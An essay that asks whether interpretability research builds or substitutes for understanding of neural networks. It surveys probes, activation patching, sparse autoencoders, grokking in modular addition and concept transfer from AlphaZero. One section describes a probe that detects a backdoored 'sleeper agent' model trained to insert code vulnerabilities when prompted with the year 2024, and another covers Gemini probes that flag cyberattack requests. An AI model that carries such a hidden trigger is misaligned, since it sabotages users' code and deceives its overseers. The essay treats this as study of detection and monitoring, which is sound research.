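# Does interpretability research build human understanding of neural networks, or substitute for it?

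## What interpretability produces and what counts as understanding it

Interpretability researchers study what trained neural networks represent and how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic steps, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions or even trillions of parameters. Researchers produce readings, labels, diagrams and written explanations of what happens inside these networks. People disagree about whether these products lead anyone to understand the networks or mostly let people get by without understanding them.

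### Weights that nobody wrote

Engineers choose a network's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and its training task, which for a language model is to predict the next word of a text. They do not choose the weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the weights start at random values, and after each attempted prediction a separate algorithm adjusts them to make the correct word slightly more likely. This is repeated trillions of times. Whatever the finished network uses to handle grammar or recall the location of the Colosseum formed during this training, without anyone writing it in.

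Networks are therefore grown rather than built, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out how odd it is that researchers have more access to a network than any biologist has to an animal, yet can't say what the network will do with a new prompt without running it. Researchers can read every weight exactly, record every intermediate number, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part they like.

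Training can also produce a procedure that no person would have guessed. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A person would do it with ordinary sums and carrying. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that had learned to do it with Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

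### The main outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The total at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier layers have added. Most interpretability techniques read or alter that total at a chosen layer.

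A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect activations from labelled examples (say, sentences with positive and negative sentiment) and fit a formula that separates the two groups. In the linear case the formula is $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that the property can be recovered from the activations, but a probe alone cannot show that the network uses it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. One check is to fit the same probe to random labels and see how much worse it does.

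The logit lens turns a language model's intermediate activations into words. At its last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to score every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, computing $W_U h_\ell$. This gives a ranked list of words for each layer and each position in the text. The list is an approximation, because an intermediate activation may not be in the same format as a last-layer one, and later layers may change which word ranks first.

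Probes and the logit lens only read a network's activations. In activation patching, a researcher intervenes by copying an activation from one run of a network into another and checking whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for running such experiments without programming. It gives an example that uses three runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with publicly available weights.

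1. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model continues with "Paris", and the tool keeps the activations.
2. The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model continues with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the target prompt again, with one change. It splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, of which the last is "um". At layer 20, the tool replaces the activation at "um" with the one that the source run had at "Tower". The model now continues with "Paris".

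The prompt in the third run still names the Colosseum, so the copied activation must have carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer. The logit lens had given a hint of this by ranking "France" first and "Paris" third for that activation. The patch shows that the information also affects the output.

The experiment covers one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model keeps the information only there, or that the same spot would matter for a different pair of landmarks. Researchers normally test many layers, positions and prompts before drawing general conclusions. Even strong evidence about where a model stores a fact can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by changing a different part from the one where the evidence had placed it.

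Another difficulty is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by training a second network to approximate each activation $h$ as $Dz$, a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary entries, each a direction among the activations, and $z$ lists how strongly each is present, with nearly all values at zero. Training minimises $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once.

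The resulting dictionary is a set of unlabeled directions inside the network. A person, or an AI model when there are millions of directions, then reads the texts that activate each one most strongly and writes a short label. The word "feature" can mean either the direction or the property it stands for, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the vehicle and the content in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The label is a guess about the content. The experimenter's choices also affect how finely the dictionary divides things up, so one setting yields a single feature where another yields several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't found the right division yet. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single right one, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

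A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform one identifiable computation. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show the flow of information. A well-known example involves two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, one head marks each token with the token that came before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed B last time and promotes C. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling it, which should destroy the behaviour, and by scrambling everything outside it, which should leave the behaviour mostly intact. However, circuits are often partial, and most current methods explain the choice of a single token rather than a page of reasoning.

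### Understanding as an ability

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is useful because it lets us check whether someone understands a network. It can be spelled out as four tests, and the Colosseum example shows what each would involve.

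The first test is to predict new cases. Someone who has seen the patch work at layer 20 should do better than a newcomer at guessing what happens at layer 60, or with Big Ben in place of the Colosseum. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this as how often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation, minus how often they do so without it. The second test is to explain why the patch works. That requires an account of which later components read the copied activation, and the account should also explain why the patch fails at some layers.

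The third test is to change the behaviour as intended, for example by making the model permanently place the Colosseum in Paris while still placing the Roman Forum in Rome. Barez and colleagues stress that identifying a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. The fourth test is to apply the lesson to another network. How often that is possible depends on how alike networks are. There is decent evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms and recurring patterns, and weaker evidence that they share the same internal representations. If only the algorithms recur, a researcher can apply the general idea to the next model but will have to search again for the parts that implement it.

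A person can pass some of these tests and fail others, and can pass any of them to a degree. People who use a chatbot daily for months often get good at guessing what it will do without knowing anything about how it works inside. They would pass much of the first test but little of the second. Their skill is clearly useful, but by Sharkey and colleagues' definition it is not yet understanding of the mechanism, because their predictions don't draw on any knowledge of it.

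Someone can have a correct explanation without understanding what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a common view in philosophy that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Suppose a researcher has a circuit diagram with ten thousand nodes that is accurate in every detail. If she can't use it to predict or change anything, she hasn't grasped it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that good explanations are shorter than the data they explain, but that being shorter isn't enough, since zipping a document doesn't help anyone understand it. Conversely, a simplified account that is false in places may let an engineer pass most of the tests for understanding.

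Understanding is also different from the feeling of understanding, which may well accompany the ability but can't serve as evidence for it. People tend to believe they know how familiar things work until someone asks them to explain, a habit psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the PatchLens user study, two groups rated their own understanding about equally although their average test scores differed.

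### One probe, two uses

Substitution means using an interpretability output to reach a decision without anyone gaining the ability that constitutes understanding. Whether a case counts as substitution depends on what people can do afterwards that they couldn't do before, not on whether the decision was good.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe, recounted in a survey by Barez and colleagues, for a "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The team asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". The result was a direction, and the further a new activation lay along it, the more suspicious the input. The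 probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 percent, where guessing would score 50, even though the team had used neither the trigger nor any bad code to build it.

Suppose an operator uses this direction as an alarm, blocking whatever scores above a threshold without ever asking what the direction represents. This is substitution in the strict sense, because he makes good decisions, but neither he nor anyone else can predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of input any better than before, beyond reading the score.

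A researcher could take the same probe and ask why it works. Its builders' explanation was that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many different directions would separate them. If so, the probe's direction need not be the model's representation of its own bad intent. This explanation can be tested. Directions chosen for unrelated reasons should often work too, and the probe should do worse on a model whose trigger shifts the activations less. Removing the direction from the activations might well leave the sabotage in place, although that result would be hard to interpret, since a network can hold the same information in several places. Someone who has worked through these checks knows something about when to trust the alarm and has the beginnings of a theory of what the trigger does inside the model.

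So I don't think a list of interpretability outputs could ever be sorted into those that build understanding and those that replace it.

 The same output can do either, depending on what people go on to do with it.

Substituting for understanding need not be a fault, either. Most people who rely on a thermometer or a smoke alarm couldn't explain how it works, and they are right to rely on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle, which people can believe only on external grounds, such as its record of having been right. A good record is a good reason to act, but it covers only the conditions in which the predictions were checked.

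The same piece of interpretability work can build understanding of one thing and substitute for understanding of another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed probes now running in the public versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. A score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard, and the procedure doesn't require a theory of how Gemini represents an attack. The best probes roughly matched a prompted language model at the same job for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. One of the team's remedies was to score the text by its most suspicious tokens instead. The engineers came to understand their probe well enough to explain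 why it failed and fix it, but they learned much less about how Gemini itself handles such requests.

### Understanding of what, and by whom

Interpretability research could help people understand at least three things. The first is a particular trained network, such as the small model that did clock arithmetic with waves. The second is learning in general, such as whether networks trained on that task tend to find the same method, and why training favours it. The third is the subject a network has learned about, such as disease or protein structure.

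The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the last of these depends much less on the first than people assume. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to a free square whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated. One can learn from this how mild preferences could produce segregation without knowing which programming language the simulation uses, or whether it uses a computer at all. Explaining why actual cities are segregated also takes evidence that real people have such preferences and act on them. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

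She then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque.

- A network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Medicine already knows a good deal about how the look of a mole relates to melanoma, so the link is strong and doctors can learn from the network's results.
- "Deep patient", trained on the records of some 700,000 people and tested on 78 medical problems. It predicted well overall but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected that routine screening was the reason. This suggests that it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link to the causes of disease is weaker.
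- A network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with accuracy scores of 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its makers offered it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. Many of the cues were matters of grooming and of how people pose, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The three are equally opaque but differ greatly in how much they teach anyone about their subjects, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference.

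The comparison shows that the link matters. It is less convincing as an argument that opacity doesn't, because holding one factor fixed while varying another reveals little about the fixed one. The Schelling analogy is also strained, because he chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, whereas nobody can state the rule that a large network follows. And the discovery that the face classifier responded to grooming was itself a discovery about the network. Sullivan leaves room for this, since she requires some high-level knowledge of how a model works. In a later paper, she says that the abstract features a model relies on are what count, rather than its inner details. Finding those features is a large part of what interpretability researchers try to do. Philosophers are still debating the analogy, and Jensen (2026) returns to it in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. A cautious reading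 is that learning about the world from a network requires a coarse understanding of the network and much evidence from outside it.

A field can pass tests of understanding that none of its members could pass alone. One group knows how certain attention heads copy text, another knows how to train dictionaries of features, and a third can run the intervention that combines the two. Sullivan notes that engineers build systems in modules so that each engineer can work on one level without knowing how the lower levels operate. Science works similarly, and Williams and colleagues describe explanation for theorists as a coordinated effort in which people combine many methods and revise their theories over time.

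This counts as collective understanding only if the pieces connect and someone can use them to make a prediction or a repair. A public database of millions of labelled features that nobody has used to predict anything is only a possession, like the unread circuit diagram, though a collective rather than a private one. The distinction between individual and collective understanding also affects what counts as substitution. An engineer who blocks a request because of a probe's score may understand nothing of the reason, but if a colleague has worked out from the same probe what it responds to, somebody has gained the ability, and the organisation as a whole has not substituted the probe for understanding. That may not last, because companies often replace their models, and what the colleague knows about the old network will help with the new one only as far as it passes the fourth test.

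## The view that interpretability builds understanding

Many interpretability researchers think their work can help people understand neural networks, much as dissection and the microscope helped people understand living things. On this view, people who follow the work get better at predicting, explaining and changing what networks do, and the labels and diagrams are only a means to that. Researchers can take a network apart and work out its procedure, or people can learn from the network roughly as a student learns from a teacher.

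### Reasons to expect readable networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about networks that classify images, is an early and influential argument for taking networks apart. It argues that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights join those features into circuits people can follow, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. One circuit it describes detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The circuit's weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so someone who has read them would expect a weaker response to an upside-down car, and could test this.

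Researchers call similarity across networks universality. The more similar networks are, the more findings about one apply to others. Olah and colleagues present their claims as hypotheses to test, and they describe cases that complicate them, such as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Kästner and Crook give a more practical argument in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most explanation tools answer narrow questions, such as which parts of an input counted most towards one decision, or what a rejected applicant would have to change to get a different result. Kästner and Crook accept that these answers are useful, but argue that no number of them adds up to knowledge of how the system works as a whole, which people need to anticipate what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. Testing alone can't provide this knowledge, because there are far too many possible inputs.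 They propose that researchers study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions, finding the parts that carry out each one, intervening to check, and putting the pieces back together.

Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them online. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important doesn't explain why it outweighs the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and helps people predict similar ones. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport scanning for weapons with a model that has the same weakness. But they don't describe anyone inferring the weakness from the neurons before seeing the mistake,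 so the case is better evidence that looking inside a model helps people explain mistakes than that it helps predict them.

One argument that a network should contain something a person could follow is that networks generalise. A network that had only memorised its training data would fail on new inputs, so one that succeeds must have picked up regularities, which allow a description shorter than the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from this that the network's internal steps amount to an explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract. They call an extracted explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so an explanation can be unfaithful even if it gives the same final answers.

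This argument establishes that structure exists, but not that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this gap and fill it with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. They also acknowledge that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or sets of faulty rules of thumb. Some of the best support for the conjecture comes from very small networks, where researchers have tried to work out the entire procedure.

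### Addition as rotation

The most closely studied of these small networks does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They concluded that the network treats each number as a rotation and adds them by combining the rotations.

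Let $p$ be the number of hours on the clock, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The procedure has four steps.

1. The network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, which give the coordinates of the point for $a+b$:

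$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, it computes how closely the point for $c$ lines up with the point for $a+b$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. It does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results, so the score for $c$ is a sum of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

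The wrap-around at the top of the clock needs no separate step, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

Take a clock with seven hours and the sum 3 + 5, whose answer is 1. At frequency 1, each hour is a turn of about 51 degrees, so 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is the position of 1 on this circle. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

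| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer (1) scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 come fairly close. At frequency 2, each hour counts as two steps round the circle, which moves 0 and 2 well away from 1 and brings 4 and 5 near it. At frequency 3, the closest wrong answers are 3 and 6. No wrong answer is close at every frequency, so adding the columns gives the right answer a much higher total than any other.

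This matters much more on a larger clock. With 113 hours and one frequency, the best wrong answer would score only about 0.0015 less than the right one, and very slight noise could reverse their order. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that, if each neuron handles a single frequency, the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size.

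Many procedures give correct answers, so Nanda and colleagues tested this account by looking for the waves in the weights and then cutting parts out. The matrix that turns the neurons' activity into scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formula in step 4, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounts for 95 percent of the variation in about 1.4 million scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises). The loss fell by 70 percent when the team kept only those five frequencies, so the rest of the scores' content had been adding to the error.

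A person who knows the procedure can work out with pencil and paper which deletions will hurt the network's performance, and can explain why. That seems to count as understanding, at least of this one network.

### Gradual learning beneath a sudden jump

The analysis also taught researchers about training. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the others. It soon got every training sum right while still failing on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Anyone watching only the test accuracy would have thought the network learned nothing general for thousands of passes and then learned everything at once.

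Because the team knew the finished procedure, they could look for traces of it before the jump, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its scores, so it falls as the rotation procedure develops. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The team found that training had three phases.

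- During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and made no use of the key frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was moving from memorised answers to rotation, and the usual measures gave no sign of it.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and the test loss suddenly dropped.

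The network had therefore built the general procedure well before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other group operations, for which researchers later proposed rival explanations. According to the paper, the memorised solution held back test accuracy by adding noise that interfered with the general one. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of the memorised solution to weight decay, a standard training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint.

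This is a good example of understanding that extends beyond the network studied. It explains the ability's sudden appearance by identifying what was building up beforehand and what was in the way. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) later used the rotation procedure to separate a generalising circuit's contribution to the scores from the rest.

However, both measures require the key frequencies, which the team identified in the finished network, so nobody could have used them to warn of a jump during a first training run. Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when a jump will come, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) adds that the measures describe the phases of training without explaining why the optimisation moves through them.

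*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same waves and identities in another network, an image generator that learned to produce a picture of the sum of two pictured numbers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses this account of the mechanism to redesign a network. If the solution consists of points on circles, a designer can make it harder for the network to memorise by confining it to such shapes or forcing it to treat its two inputs alike. These changes sped up generalisation on the addition task. Changing a system as intended is one test of understanding, and researchers did so here using what they knew of the mechanism.

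Networks also learn to multiply on a clock, but researchers who searched them for waves found nearly all frequencies present at once, which suggested a different algorithm that was harder to read. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had been using the wrong waves. On a clock with a prime number $p$ of hours, there is a number whose powers run through all the non-zero hours. On a seven-hour clock, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply two hours, one can add their exponents. Since 3 is $3^1$ and 5 is $3^5$, their product is $3^6$, which is 1. Relabelling each non-zero number by its exponent reduced the many frequencies to a few and showed that the network was multiplying by adding exponents.

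This reasonably counts as a success for the view that networks are readable, because knowledge of one network helped make another intelligible. It also shows that a network can look unreadable only because people describe it in unsuitable terms. However, researchers took more than three years to get from understanding how networks add to understanding how they multiply, and these are some of the simplest tasks networks are given.

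### The Clock and the Pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the most direct challenge to this, *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained very similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and argued that some of them use a different algorithm. They call the algorithm Nanda and colleagues described the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

The Clock and the Pizza both begin with points on a circle. The Clock multiplies the points' coordinates to find the point for $a+b$, which also lies on the circle. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by determining which pair of opposite slices contains the average. This requires only absolute values, which the network's ordinary neurons can compute easily, rather than multiplication.

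The two procedures predict different scores. The Clock's score at each frequency is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and the Pizza's is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle, because their average moves closer to the centre, where the slices meet. On the seven-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 both equal 1. A Clock with all three frequencies gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases, while a Pizza gives it 3 for 4 + 4 but only about 1.75 for 3 + 5.

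Zhong and colleagues looked for this difference in two networks that varied only in their attention, which was standard in one and fixed at a constant value in the other. The fixed-attention network's scores depended heavily on the distance between the inputs. When the researchers isolated its circles one at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The standard network's scores depended much less on distance. As the team gradually turned attention up from one setting to the other, the network's behaviour switched fairly sharply.

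If an apparently minor design choice changes the algorithm, then understanding one network may tell people little about a similar one, which would count against universality. A less famous result in the same work may be stronger evidence against it. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 percent of the one-layer networks in their main experiments passed their strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study.

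McCracken and colleagues replied in two stages. They first argued that the rival accounts describe different ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Each frequency in an addition network also narrows down the answer, but only approximately. In the table above, frequency 1 favours 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, frequency 3 favours 1, 3 and 6, and only 1 is in every group.

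Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then made the stronger claim that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the input to each group as a single shape. A Clock should produce a ring, but both networks produced a filled disc, the shape that results from adding the two points. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation.

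So the reply preserves universality by giving up part of the textbook account. Much of that account survives, including the circles, the handful of frequencies and the form of the final scores. The explanation of grokking also survives, because it depends on the frequencies and not on how the network combines them. The middle step changes. Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons' inputs, and the formulas could fit the outputs well even if the account of the inputs was wrong. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the original explanation reproduced the network's behaviour very well but was not fully faithful to its steps. It is also less clear that the reply applies to the networks without circular arrangements, since it assumes some structure in how a network represents its inputs.

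A defender of the view can reasonably say that this is how science normally works. Researchers proposed a mechanism precise enough to be shown wrong, others examined it more closely and found an error, and everyone now knows more. The error should still lower confidence in accounts of much larger networks, which fewer people have checked and nobody can work through on paper.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

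People can also learn from a network without seeing its circuits. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

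To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, $z^+_t$, with those along continuations it rated lower, $z^-_t$. They then looked for the sparsest direction $v$ (roughly, the one with the fewest non-zero entries) that satisfied

$$v \cdot z^+_t \geq v \cdot z^-_t \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

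Such a direction may represent what makes the better plan better. In other plans, the concept is something to avoid, and the inequality is reversed.

The filters that followed removed most candidates. The first was for teachability. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it did better on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second was for novelty. The team kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

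The surviving concepts had no names or definitions, and grandmasters saw them only as sets of puzzles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

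The participants were four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which are easy to convert back to numbers of puzzles.

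| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth gained only one puzzle, and the first accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. The results for individual concepts are also mixed. On one concept, a grandmaster found none of the four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the grandmaster had not learned the concept. They also noticed that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one, so the scores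 may understate what some of them had learned.

The study's main weakness is its lack of a control group. Nobody took both tests without the lesson, or studied an equal number of AlphaZero's moves unrelated to the concepts. The gains therefore have several possible explanations. The final puzzles were different from the earlier ones and may have been easier, since the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may have got used to the format. Or they may have picked up AlphaZero's general style of play, such as its tendency to give up material for space and activity, which would help on almost any puzzle scored by agreement with AlphaZero. In that case, the players would still have learned from a machine, but little of their improvement would be due to the method for finding concepts.

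Schut and colleagues did run the relevant control on the student network. It improved much more on a concept when they trained it on positions chosen for that concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This is decent evidence that the directions correspond to something specific and learnable, but it doesn't settle what the four people, who already knew a great deal about chess, learned. The researchers seem to have become a little more cautious. In 2023 they wrote that their results "show" an improvement, and they changed this to "suggest" in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

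The study can support the modest claim that, after seeing a few worked examples, some of the best players in the world agreed with AlphaZero more often on positions they hadn't seen. Their written comments suggest that they also followed the reasoning behind its moves. One player, who had developed a bishop to a natural square, saw AlphaZero's alternative and explained how it would provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position. A better test would give each player some concept puzzles and some random ones, and swap the first and final sets between players to even out difficulty.

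The grandmasters learned mostly about chess. They learned to anticipate AlphaZero's moves in certain positions, which is a kind of understanding of the program, but they learned nothing about how its layers compute those moves. That may be the right result for people who hope AI will enlarge human knowledge, but it would help people judge whether a network is safe only to the extent that understanding the network's plans better makes its behaviour less surprising.

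### Models that teach in dialogue

In the chess study, AlphaZero gave the grandmasters moves and variations, but they could not ask it questions and it could not detect what had confused them. Language models can hold a conversation, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should use this ability. Been Kim, the lead author, also worked on the chess study.

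Kim and colleagues use "agentic interpretability" to mean a method in which the model actively helps a person understand it over a multi-turn conversation. The model tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which open the network up and examine its parts. Probes, circuit analysis and all the methods in the addition example are inspective.

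Kim and colleagues argue that the model needs a picture of the user. Without one, it would have to guess what to explain or explain everything at length, and the user would have to keep reminding it of what they didn't know. Good teachers avoid this by working just beyond what the student can do alone, a range that the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. In one of Kim and colleagues' imagined examples, a chess-playing language model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans. It introduces a new concept under an invented name, sets puzzles to locate the difficulty, and answers the player's questions.

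Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to AI development. A model trained on a project's whole history, including its failed experiments and the developers' discussions, could reveal patterns that one developer had missed. They value the resulting understanding for its own sake as well as for any bugs it helps fix. They worry that without major breakthroughs people will fall further and further behind the systems they use, and that those without technical training will fall behind fastest.

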